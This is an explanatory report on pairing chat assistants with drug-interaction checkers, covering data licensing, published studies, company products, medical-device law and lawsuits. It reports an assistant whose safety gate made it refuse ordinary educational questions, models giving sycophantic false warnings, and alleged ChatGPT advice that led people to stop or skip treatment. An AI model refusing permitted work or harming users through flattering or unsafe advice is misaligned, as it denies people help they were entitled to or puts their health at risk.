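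A checker that is down can look exactly like one that has found no interactions. In *Drug interaction not working*, a thread on the forum of the free medical-records program OpenEMR, a user reported entering ibuprofen and warfarin and getting no warning. Another user explained that the program still queries a US government service that closed in January 2024. It gets no data back and displays "No interactions found". A company can detect this kind of failure by having its software check a known dangerous pair every few minutes and raise an alarm if the result is empty.

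Bresnick argues that if a system can't send a drug question to a structured database, it should refuse to answer and refer the user to a pharmacist. That prevents false reassurance, but it also withholds warnings that a good model would usually get right, perhaps from someone asking at night when the pharmacy is closed. During an outage, an assistant could instead pass on the model's warnings, tell the user that the interaction checker isn't working, and decline to call any combination safe. It could also keep a short local list of the most dangerous drug pairs.

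When the model and the checker disagree, the right response depends on which one flags a problem. If the checker returns "avoid" and the model flags nothing, the assistant should give the warning and ask about anything that might change it, such as whether the drug is a cream. If the model flags a pair that the database's editors assessed and cleared, the software can reasonably drop the warning, provided it has matched the drug names with high confidence. If the model flags a pair and the database has no record of it, the assistant should keep the warning but explain that the database doesn't confirm it. Pharmacists who reviewed these disagreements weekly would find gaps in the database as well as errors in the model.

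### Where would the data come from?

The US National Library of Medicine used to run a free interaction service that needed no licence. In July 2023 it announced that it would close the service in about six months, and its *FAQs* confirm that the service ended on 2 January 2024. Neither page gives a reason. An OpenEMR user wrote that the company behind the data had stopped providing it for free, which is plausible because one of the service's two sources was DrugBank, which sells interaction data. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs, an earlier public source, stopped publishing interactions in November 2014.

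The National Library of Medicine still offers RxNorm's drug names for free, though interaction data costs money. The library's *Terms of Service* allows each user 20 requests a second, or 100 with a free key. If two million people a week asked about three drug names each, the average would be about ten requests a second, with much higher peaks. A large company would therefore probably install the downloadable version of RxNorm, which has no such limit.

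DDInter is the best-known open alternative for interactions. Joshi used it to build a free replacement for the closed service and compared the results with those from the old service. DDInter contained 721 of the 793 high-priority pairs that he could still test (91%), close to the 90% assumed in the calculation above. It contained only 29% of the interactions that the old service took from DrugBank, which Joshi attributes to DrugBank's many minor entries. DDInter's downloadable files give severity levels but don't explain the mechanism, so the model would have to supply an explanation from its training.

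DDInter's licence also prohibits commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. A company that sells subscriptions to a chat assistant would probably need separate permission. Kontsioti and colleagues could consult the British and French lists online, while Micromedex required a subscription. However, permission to read a list, or to copy it for research, doesn't give a company the right to build it into a product.

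Most chat companies would therefore have to buy a licence, usually on terms negotiated privately with the publisher. A licence doesn't guarantee a permanent supply. DrChrono, which sells medical-records software, told customers that its Lexicomp database would end on 28 June 2024 and that First Databank would replace it. DoseSpot's *Transitioning to API v2 and the Medi-Span Drug Database* warned that the company's Lexicomp data would soon stop updating, and that customers who hadn't begun to switch could be putting patients at risk. Since publishers disagree about which drug pairs interact, a chat assistant that changed supplier could suddenly start giving different answers.

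The parts of the system also update at different speeds. RxNorm changes monthly and the French list yearly, while DrChrono's new supplier promised weekly updates instead of monthly ones. A new medicine may therefore reach patients before its name is added to the software. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs struggle to distinguish a new, correctly spelled name from a misspelling. An assistant that changed a new brand name to a similar older one would check the wrong drug, so it should ask the user to confirm any correction.

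An assistant used worldwide needs drug data for each country, because RxNorm covers the US market and the same brand name can mean different drugs in different places. Flomax is a prostate medicine in the United States but has been the name of an anti-inflammatory in Italy. Current models can't reliably supply the missing data from memory. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and two other recent models on Indian prescriptions, which rarely print the generic name. Most of the medication details the models made up were incorrectly inferred generic names. The assistant also needs to know which country the medicine came from, which may not be the country the user is writing from if they are travelling or bought it online.

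## What happened when language models were combined with rules or drug databases?

Researchers have given language models official drug lists, prescribing documents, web searches and fixed safety rules, and most of these additions raised average scores. Some also caused new errors. One model stopped warning about dangerous pairs when a search failed to find them in a list, and another began to report interactions among drugs that had none. None of the experiments compares a model alone, a checker alone and the two together on ordinary people's questions about drug combinations, so the evidence on routing comes from partial comparisons.

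### An official list and questions like a patient's

In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the questions most like those people ask a chat assistant. They wrote questions in Korean such as "Can Clocin and Simvatin tablets be taken together?" and took the answers from South Korea's official list of contraindications, which rules out that pair because it can damage muscle. Half of the 100 drug pairs in their test were on the list, and licensed pharmacists had confirmed that the other half were not contraindicated.

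GPT-4o mini first answered on its own. It then answered using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searched the list and added the closest matches to the model's input. This resembles a required lookup, except that the search ranks entries by how similar their text is to the question instead of looking up drug codes.

Accuracy rose from 51% to 79%. (The paper's abstract gives 89%, but its detailed results fit 79%.) The kind of error changed completely, as the published scores make it possible to work out:

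| | Dangerous pairs caught | Harmless pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 49 or 50 of 50 | 48 or 49 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini with the list | 29 of 50 | Few or none |

On its own, the model warned about almost everything, so its warnings did not help users tell dangerous pairs from safe ones. When it could search the list, it rarely gave a false warning, but it missed 21 dangerous pairs. All 21 were on the list, but the search failed to find them, and the model told the user that there was no contraindication. It had warned about at least 20 of them when it answered alone, so an empty search result seems to have stopped it from warning.

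A lookup by drug code would have found all 50 pairs if the software had mapped the names correctly. The search worked better when a question named only one drug, finding the right entry for 44 of 50 drugs contraindicated in pregnancy. Bang and colleagues did not test the list without the model, but that test would have shown little because the list supplied the right answers.

### Which models gain from drug information?

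In *DART*, Barone, Laudante and colleagues (2025) collected the official prescribing documents for 16,029 medicines sold in Italy and used a large model to condense each one to at most 450 words. To check a pair of drugs, they gave the two summaries to a smaller model, which classified the pair as interacting or not. On 100 hand-labelled examples, they compared this method with four public websites and with models working alone.

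| System | Sensitivity | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs.com | 81% | 70% |
| Medscape | 71% | 76% |
| WebMD | 67% | 68% |
| RxList | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-4o alone | 79% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 alone | 77% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 23% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with summaries | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B alone | 21% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B with summaries | 46% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B alone | 23% | 84% |
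| Mistral 7B with summaries | 30% | 78% |

The summaries raised Llama's sensitivity from 22.9% to 84.3%, higher than any of the four websites. Mistral barely improved with the same summaries, so having the right facts in the input was not enough. A company would have to test each model with its database before relying on the pair.

Llama's lead over Drugs.com amounts to one or two interactions in a test of 100 examples. The published figures are also inconsistent, since they imply between 43 and 56 interactions among those examples, depending on the system. Barone and colleagues don't say who labelled the examples or which source the labels were based on, so some of the websites' apparent errors may be disagreements with that source.

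A test on pharmacy exam questions also found the clearest gains in small models. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) used 141 multiple-choice questions from a website that prepares people for the US pharmacist licence. OpenAI's o3 model picked out the key terms in each question, the Medical Chat service returned up to 200 words of drug information, and the model under test then answered. Scores rose by 7 to 21 percentage points in five models, but the gain was statistically significant only in the three smallest.

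The added information also turned some correct answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 42 wrong answers and turned 10 right ones wrong. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it corrected 35 and turned 25 wrong, so the net gain of ten questions could be chance. The researchers tested retrieval only on models that had scored 75% or less without it, which excluded GPT-5, at 92%.

Some of the improvement may have come from o3, which scored 89% on the same exam and helped with every question. Medical Chat also relies on a language model, so DrugRAG is not a test of a fixed table. Kazemzadeh and colleagues considered Lexidrug and UpToDate but found access to them too restricted. Restricted access may be one reason so few experiments combine a model with the databases pharmacists use.

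Results for stronger models are mixed. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models found prescribing errors with and without retrieval. Four improved with retrieval, but the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 51% of the errors alone and 49% with retrieval. Ong and colleagues suggest that a model may not follow retrieved facts that conflict with its training, and may then give an ambiguous recommendation.

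A newer model did better with retrieval in *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025). A pharmacy student and an experienced clinician rated four models' advice for 12 patients on five measures, including interaction detection. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model whose average rating rose on all five with retrieval, though the gains were small. The largest was from 4.25 to 4.54.

### Searching the web and the literature

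Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, tested whether a web search helps GPT-4o identify drug interactions. In the summer of 2025 they gave the model 83 lists of three to six medicines and asked it to name the interacting pair or say that there was none. It answered each list five times without web search and five times with the option to run one search. The researchers took the correct answers from Lexicomp.

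On average, GPT-4o was right 54.7% of the time from its own knowledge and 69.2% of the time with the search. The improvement came entirely from lists that contained an interaction:

| Lexicomp grade of the interaction | Lists | Right all five times, own knowledge | Right all five times, web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| C (monitor) | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| D (consider changing treatment) | 23 | 10 | 20 |
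| X (avoid) | 6 | 1 | 4 |

For the 24 lists without an interaction, the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 40% with the search. Most real questions probably resemble those lists more than the others, so the search would probably make GPT-4o much less accurate in ordinary use, even though it improved the model's results in the researchers' test. If 50 of 1,000 lists contained an interaction, the rates in that test imply that GPT-4o would be right all five times on about 609 lists from its own knowledge and on about 116 with the search.

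Henry and colleagues suggest that the false alarms may reflect sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to expect. Another possible reason is that the search led to websites that list more interactions than Lexicomp. Either way, a company that switched on web search to make its assistant safer would need to measure false warnings separately.

AI tools that search medical research instead of the open web can still give wrong answers. OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for clinicians that, according to the company, almost two-thirds of US physicians use. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing advice for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. The tool also answered a question about managing a miscarriage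 by summarizing research that did not apply.

Two examples are too few to give an error rate, but they illustrate how retrieving literature differs from applying a rule. A program that stores a maximum dose can check any dose against it. A search tool can find a relevant article, but the model must still work out whether the article covers this patient and what dose follows from it. Bergsbaken advises using such tools together with other resources.

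### Fixed rules and questions from the public

DoseBench, Kousar and colleagues' test on painkiller doses, also measured a program that uses only fixed rules. DoseBench does not cover interactions, but 145 of its 230 questions come from Reddit, so those are closer to what people type than the clean drug lists in most tests.

Two annotators decided each answer from the products' US labels. The Extra Strength Tylenol label, for example, allows 1,000 mg every six hours and at most 3,000 mg in 24 hours. The annotators agreed on 222 of the 230 questions and then settled the other eight, which left 74 marked "yes", 114 "no" and 42 "ambiguous". Eight models then answered each question five times, and the researchers used each model's most common answer.

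The most dangerous error is a false approval, in which the model allows a dose that the rules prohibit. The models approved 14.0% to 60.5% of the prohibited doses. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved a 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol twice a day. It checked the general limit of 4,000 mg a day but not the limit of 1,000 mg for a single dose.

Kousar and colleagues then gave the models a sheet with the relevant dosing rules and warnings. Each column below shows the result without the sheet, followed by the result with it.

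| Model | Correct answers | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 55% → 67% | 15% → 15% | 79% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% → 66% | 23% → 29% | 69% → 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% → 57% | 48% → 40% | 10% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58% → 65% | 25% → 26% | 17% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53% → 57% | 14% → 15% | 57% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 55% | 29% → 29% | 33% → 2% |
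| Llama-3-8B | 50% → 55% | 36% → 28% | 19% → 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% → 47% | 61% → 48% | 7% → 10% |

All eight models became more accurate when given a page of rules, but only three gave fewer false approvals, and three gave more. GPT-5.4-mini approved 26 of the 114 prohibited doses without the rules and 33 with them. Six models also became worse at identifying questions that could not be settled, perhaps because the rules made those questions look answerable.

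A short reminder to check the strength, the earlier doses, the timing and any missing information reduced false approvals in every model, and GPT-5.4-mini made none. However, that model's accuracy fell to 31% because it called too many questions ambiguous. A program that always answered "no" would score 50%. Using the sheet and the reminder together raised accuracy in seven of the eight models and reduced false approvals in seven.

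The two newest OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off, so they may do better in an assistant that lets them reason before answering. The improvement could be large for questions that require adding up several doses over a day.

The rule-only program did far worse than any model. It used fixed text patterns to extract the drug, the strength and the times from each question, then checked them against the label's minimum interval and 24-hour limit. It processed only 38 of the 230 questions and answered 13 of those correctly. It could not parse another 189, 162 of them because it failed to extract the timing, and it had no matching rule for the remaining three.

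Even when the program interpreted the question correctly, its answer was wrong about two-thirds of the time. One possible reason is that, by design, it normally used the label's recommended amount for the next dose instead of the amount the person had asked about. It could therefore approve a single dose that was far too large, even though the label's rules were correct.

These results measure how well the program parsed people's questions more than they measure the value of rules. Questions for an interaction lookup should be easier to parse, because the lookup needs two drug names and usually no times. Kousar and colleagues did not test the most promising combination, in which a model extracts the doses and times, asks for whatever is missing, and leaves the calculation to fixed rules. If an assistant had to obtain and follow a checker's result before answering, and no model read the questions,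 a parsing failure rate like this program's 82% would force it to turn most people away.

### A hybrid against a hospital's rule system

Zhu and colleagues tested a system that similarly split the work between a model and fixed rules. They ran it on 100 real inpatient records from one hospital and looked for five kinds of problem in each, including interactions, wrong doses and risks to special populations such as people with poor kidney function. The records contained 37 real problems.

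The hospital already had a rule-based system that doctors and pharmacists had maintained for over 20 years. A pharmacist with more than ten years' experience also reviewed the records from memory. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reviewer | Real problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, from memory | 17 of 37 | 0 |
| Hospital's rule system | 25 of 37 | 23 |
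| Hybrid | 26 of 37 | 9 |

The hybrid found only one more problem than the rules did. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms, 9 instead of 23, which would matter in a hospital where alert fatigue is common.

The rule system found none of the risks to special populations, while the hybrid found most of them. Zhu and colleagues explain that details such as frailty or kidney function often appear only in written notes, which the rules can't process. But the two systems' totals were almost equal, so the rules must have found at least as many of the other problems as the hybrid did. A hospital that replaced its rules with the hybrid could therefore lose some correct warnings.

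The comparison also favoured the hybrid. The same pharmacist decided which answers were correct by reviewing the records again with help from the hybrid's own database. If the hospital's rules flagged a real problem that was missing from that database, the pharmacist might not have recognised it, and the study would have counted the alert as a false alarm.

Most of the hybrid's false alarms seem to have come from checks on whether the patient had a reason to take the drug. For example, it flagged saline because the package insert does not list dissolving medicines or flushing lines, which are both routine uses in hospitals. Its interaction warnings were almost always right.

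A second experiment compared ways of giving the model drug information. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 1,000 prescriptions with errors that contradicted the drugs' package inserts. The model found 52% of the errors without any drug information, 76% with the complete inserts, and 95% with only the facts that the database queries had selected. The share of its warnings that were correct rose from 39% to 58% and then 79%. Selecting the facts also cost slightly less than supplying whole inserts.

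The 95% figure probably overstates how well the hybrid would do with real patients, because each invented error broke a rule stated in an insert. The hybrid found only 70% of the problems in the hospital's records.

### Running a safety check on every task

A check can also do harm when it runs unnecessarily. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe an assistant that their company, TietAI, developed for clinicians. They tested it on HealthBench Professional, 525 cases that OpenAI built from clinicians' conversations. A language model grades each answer against written criteria.

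The assistant has a safety gate with a short list of dangerous combinations of a drug and a patient's condition, such as ACE inhibitors (blood-pressure drugs) in pregnancy. For example, the gate should make the assistant refuse or add a warning if a clinician asks it to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for a patient with a fever. Loperamide can be dangerous when an infection is causing the diarrhoea.

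When the developers applied the gate to every kind of task, the score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50 cases. The assistant had begun refusing educational questions and requests for help correcting misinformation because they mentioned drugs. The developers then limited the gate to prescriptive documents such as prescriptions, discharge instructions and clinical notes. Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit the narrower gate with a gain of 2.2 points on all 525 cases.

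Neither number is precise. With 50 cases, the sampling error is about 7 points, and the developers warn that such small samples misled them. For example, another rule seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 cases but subtracted 2.5 on the full set. The 2.2-point gain is about as large as the sampling error for 525 cases. TietAI also tested its own product, and no outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

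The gate was not fully deterministic either, because it was largely about 150 lines of instructions that the model had to follow. Software might avoid the refusals if it ran a fixed check only after identifying a request for personal advice. But a gate that reacts to any message naming two drugs could cause the same problem in a chat assistant, for example when a student asks why two medicines interact.

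The developers also tried forcing the assistant to run its drug safety tool first. The score fell again, apparently because the check took effort away from gathering evidence. A company that requires a lookup could avoid this by running the checker outside the model's own sequence of steps.

### Pharmacists working with a model

Ong and colleagues wrote 40 complex hospital cases from 16 specialties and hid 91 prescribing errors in them. Drug interactions were among the three most common types of error. Six pharmacists, four of them with two to five years of experience, also reviewed the cases, with and without advice from a model. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval because that version had done best in the earlier comparison.

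The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), so six pharmacists were too few to show whether the advice helped. For errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists with the model found 66%, about 1.5 times as many as they found alone. The model alone found 52% of those errors.

Dosing errors were the exception, as the pharmacists found 52% of them alone but only 43% with the model's help. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice differs between regions and that the model had no curated or up-to-date dosing guidelines. Its wrong advice may have led the pharmacists to drop correct judgements, and an untrained person would be even less likely to notice the mistake.

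The study does not show whether a model helps more than a checker. Ong and colleagues left out a rule-based system because these systems vary so much between hospitals and some pharmacists would have known the chosen one better than others.

### What a direct comparison would need

To compare the designs fairly, researchers would give the same questions to a model alone, a checker alone, a model with a required lookup and a model behind a binding gate. The questions should come from the public and be left unedited, with their misspellings, brand names and missing details. A panel of pharmacists, not the database under test, should decide the right answers.

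If 5% of questions in ordinary use involve an actionable interaction, a test that matches that mix would need about 4,000 questions to include 200 dangerous pairs. Researchers could use fewer questions by including a higher share of dangerous pairs and then weighting the results to match the real mix.

Recording the model's answer before each lookup would also show any correct warnings it drops after the lookup, as GPT-4o mini did in the Korean test.

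## What do companies offer, and what do regulators and courts require?

OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to official drug names, drug labels and patients' medical records, but its announcements don't mention an interaction checker. Advertising one for patients may subject a company to rules that a general assistant avoids, because device regulators look mainly at what a company says its software is for. But courts could ask a company without a checker why it didn't use a safeguard that pharmacies have had for decades.

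### What the assistants can look up

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that links ChatGPT to nine public healthcare sources. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) names five of them, including RxNorm, which supplies drug names and codes, and DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labels. None of the five is a graded interaction table. Healthcare organisations and eligible US clinicians can use the plugin, but ordinary ChatGPT users can't.

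Labels contain interaction warnings. A pharmacist who used the plugin to look up simvastatin would find clarithromycin listed as contraindicated. But labels often warn about a class, such as strong CYP3A4 inhibitors, and give only a few examples, so the model has to determine whether the second drug belongs to that class. Labels also have no common severity scale. If neither label mentions the other drug, that may only mean that the manufacturers had nothing to report when they wrote the labels.

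The consumer version has less information about drugs and more about the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists connections to medical records, Apple Health and apps for diet and exercise. When OpenAI made the feature widely available in July, a spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the company was starting with the sources that give the most useful health context and would look into others. Anthropic's product for healthcare organisations connects Claude to Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes and a provider registry, according to *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars*.

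| Product | Who can use it | Sources named | Interaction table named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with the public data plugin | Healthcare organisations, eligible US clinicians | RxNorm, DailyMed, PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, Medicare coverage rules | No |
| Health in ChatGPT | The public | Medical records, Apple Health, wellness apps | No |
| Claude for Healthcare | Healthcare organisations | Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes, provider registry, patient records | No |

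It is unclear whether Gemini, Copilot or the consumer version of Claude consults an interaction database. Microsoft has said that Copilot bases health answers on sources such as Harvard Health, which publishes articles for the public.

Consumer ChatGPT therefore seems closest to an optional lookup for questions about drug combinations. It can search the web, and it can use a connected record "when relevant", but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it must check the combination before answering.

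OpenAI relies mainly on physicians' ratings to show that its answers are safe. For ChatGPT with connected records, physicians rated responses safe in 99.1% of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39. The 27 tasks were ones that clinicians do, with a patient's chart available. They included medication review, but OpenAI gives no separate result for drug interactions and does not report how often ChatGPT warned about harmless pairs.

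Outsiders can partly test whether an interaction checker controls an assistant's answers by asking about the same pair of drugs under many different names. If the answer changes from "avoid" to "fine", no checker is controlling the answers for that pair. But if the answer is right every time, a tester can't tell whether it came from a lookup or from the model's training.

### Should the rules or the model decide?

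Wolters Kluwer, which sells the Lexidrug and Medi-Span databases, wants fixed clinical rules to determine medication recommendations. Its *Trusted medication intelligence to support high-stakes clinical decisions* (2026) argues that a language model's role is to interpret and present this content, "not to change, override, or independently generate medication recommendations". It lists interaction checks, allergy checks and dosing as areas where instructions written by clinicians should apply before the model does anything.

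Its reasons are consistency, traceability and expert review. It also cites a 2025 study in which a general model scored 54% on basic interaction checks. That is close to the 54.7% that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored in Henry and colleagues' test.

Christian Hartman, a vice president at the company, adds two arguments in Medical Economics' *Why ‘off-the-shelf’ general-purpose LLMs aren’t fit for medication use cases* (2026). The first is that drug guidance can change within six months, while a model's training stays fixed. This argument is strong for new drugs and recent label changes, but weaker for well-known pairs such as simvastatin and clarithromycin. The second is that general models tend to answer questions they should decline, when clinicians would prefer to be told that the system has no answer.

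Hartman also points out that kidney function, age and other illnesses determine whether a drug is suitable. But a lookup based only on two drug names also leaves out those details. Both articles are about clinicians and hospitals, and neither covers what should happen when a member of the public asks at night about a combination that isn't in the table.

OpenAI has chosen to improve the model's judgement and, for professionals, to give it sources. Its explanation of HealthBench, its test of health answers, suggests a reason for this choice, though OpenAI doesn't present the choice as an argument against checkers. Physicians write the criteria, which cover things a checker's severity grade doesn't do: explaining clearly, sending people to a doctor when necessary and taking account of the individual.

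Developers who have tried to force a lookup give a more practical reason. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's assistant scored lower when it had to run its drug safety tool first. A table would also seldom fix most of the failures in Normand and colleagues' study. Both findings support leaving room for judgement, but they come from tools for clinicians, so they don't show that a patient would be safer with no checker.

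Some official advice also assumes that the model will answer and the reader will check. France's health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé, tells patients in *Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2026) to ask an AI for its sources and read them, because the AI may have invented them. This works well enough for a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis, but less well for someone who has to decide tonight whether two tablets are safe together and whose source is a drug label written for doctors.

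### What have health agencies warned about?

In November 2026 France's medicines agency, ANSM, warned in *Médicaments et traitements* that an AI's advice about medicines can be dangerous. *L'ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l'IA pour doser les médicaments* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the agency had counted eight people in France who suffered adverse effects after following such advice, one of whom needed hospital care. The agency asked people to check every chatbot answer against the medicine's leaflet or with a health professional.

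What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026), whose headline mentions overdoses and translation errors, dates the reports from 2024 to 2026. Jonniaux's *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA* (2026) describes overdoses of paracetamol and migraine medicines, and adds that the true number of cases could be much higher. That is likely, because a case is counted only if someone connects the harm to a chatbot and reports it. Drug-safety centres in five French cities had taken up the subject in August, when Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues (2026) published *When generative AI goes off the rails*.

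Eight reports can't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many people in France followed an AI's advice without harm. They do suggest that a company worried about medicines should check for more than interactions. A table of drug pairs can't detect that someone has taken too much of one painkiller. The name-mapping step could help in one common situation, when someone takes two cold remedies without realising that both contain paracetamol. For other overdoses, the assistant would need dose limits and a way to add up what the person has already taken, a task that both models and fixed rules did badly in DoseBench.

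In the United States, ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports ECRI's view that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare. The ranking draws on the concerns of engineers, scientists and clinicians and isn't a count of injuries. ECRI also warned that models tend to give answers that please the user. An interaction checker would solve that problem only if the model could not downplay or contradict the checker's result.

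These are warnings to the public and don't require OpenAI or anyone else to change a product. Regulators would have much more power over an assistant that counted as a medical device.

### Would a checker make an assistant a medical device?

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. To judge intent, the FDA looks at what the company says about the product, including in its advertising. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore matters legally, not only as advice to users, but a disclaimer may not protect a company whose marketing suggests otherwise.

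The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

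A hospital's interaction alerts can usually meet all four criteria. An assistant that advises a patient fails the third, however good its database is. The company then can't use this exemption and has to rely on the assistant's stated purpose or on the FDA's decision not to enforce the rules, but failing the criterion does not make the assistant a device.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a professional one specific instruction risked losing the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate. This change helps a checker that tells a doctor to avoid a combination. It does not help the same checker in a patient's chat, because the exemption still covers only software for professionals.

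An older FDA policy lists low-risk software that the agency doesn't intend to regulate even if it counts as a device. One example is a program that has users enter an herb and a drug they want to take together, then reports whether the literature describes an interaction and of what type. Such a program closely resembles the interaction checkers that Drugs.com and WebMD have offered the public for years.

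The example covers reporting what is known about a pair of drugs, but it doesn't clearly cover telling a particular person what to do. An assistant that showed the record for kratom and alprazolam would stay close to the example, but one that used the person's age, kidney function and other medicines to approve a dose would depart from it. It is uncertain how the FDA would treat either one inside a chat assistant. Still, in the United States, a checker that only reports its record probably adds little regulatory risk, and a company could argue that it is less risky than a model that generates its own personal advice.

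European law is stricter. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on software that Philips sold to French hospitals for intensive care and anaesthesia. One function compared a patient's data with the drugs the doctor was considering, to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The court decided that software with such a function is a medical device, even though it doesn't act directly on the body. The court excluded software that only stores, archives or transmits data, and EU guidance also excludes software that only performs a simple search.

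A page where anyone can type two drug names might count as a simple search. An assistant that checks the medicines listed in a user's connected record looks much more like the Philips software. This gives companies an incentive to leave out patient information, even though that information reduced false alarms in hospitals.

Under the EU's device rules, software that informs treatment decisions is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and an outside body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as some drug interactions can. The AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need this outside assessment, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National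 Law Review, July 2026) describes the amendment.

A company that wants to keep its assistant outside Europe's device rules might therefore be reluctant to route questions to a checker. But leaving out the checker may not be enough, because the rules depend on a product's purpose rather than its technology. An assistant promoted as a personal medicines adviser could count as a device even if the model answered every question without a checker. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of its first release of ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It gave no reason, and device law is only one possible explanation.

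Regulators could remove much of this incentive by stating that passing on a published interaction record unchanged does not by itself make an assistant a medical device. They would still need to decide whether a binding gate does, since it turns the record into an instruction.

### Which lawsuits concern medicines?

The parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court in October 2026. They say in their complaint that she reduced her daily dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. No court has tested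 the claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

An interaction checker would have had nothing to check, because the case involves a decision to stop a single drug. A label lookup might not have helped either. The US label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose gradually over at least two weeks, since stopping suddenly can trigger seizures. An assistant with access to that text could have produced an official-looking schedule. If the parents' account is right, the assistant should have sent her to her doctor before discussing any schedule.

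*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two other recent suits against OpenAI. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment for a blood clot in the lung, which nearly killed him. Iowa's attorney general accuses the company of harming children and misleading parents. Neither suit involves a drug combination. The suit by Sam Nelson's parents does, but ChatGPT had warned him, so the failure there was not obviously a missing lookup either.

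### Could a company be negligent for not using a checker?

To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the injury. The availability of an interaction checker matters most in deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

Following common practice does not prove that a company was careful. In the classic case, two tugs lost their barges in a 1928 storm off the US east coast. Their crews had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners at the time didn't supply them. A federal appeals court still held the owner responsible in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available safeguard. A plaintiff could make the same argument about chat companies that don't use interaction checkers, since checkers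 are on sale and pharmacies have used them for decades.

Hand later put the test for reasonable care into a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Courts don't usually calculate these numbers, but the formula helps to show what the two sides would dispute. A checker's burden includes more than the licence fee. It also includes the people who stop a medicine they need because of a false warning.

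The result could depend on the model. At the error rates used earlier for 1,000 questions, a checker that could only add warnings would catch less than one dangerous pair that ChatGPT-5 missed and add about 54 false warnings. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the benefit doesn't justify the false warnings. For a model like DeepSeek-Chat, which missed 41 of 50 dangerous pairs, the same checker would catch roughly 30 more. A company would find it much harder to defend running such a model without a checker, especially if its own tests had revealed the misses.

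The plaintiff must also show that the lookup would have changed the outcome. This is easiest to show when the assistant called a drug combination safe, the main databases all listed it as one to avoid, and the person then took both drugs. It is much harder when the databases disagree, or when the person had already ignored a warning.

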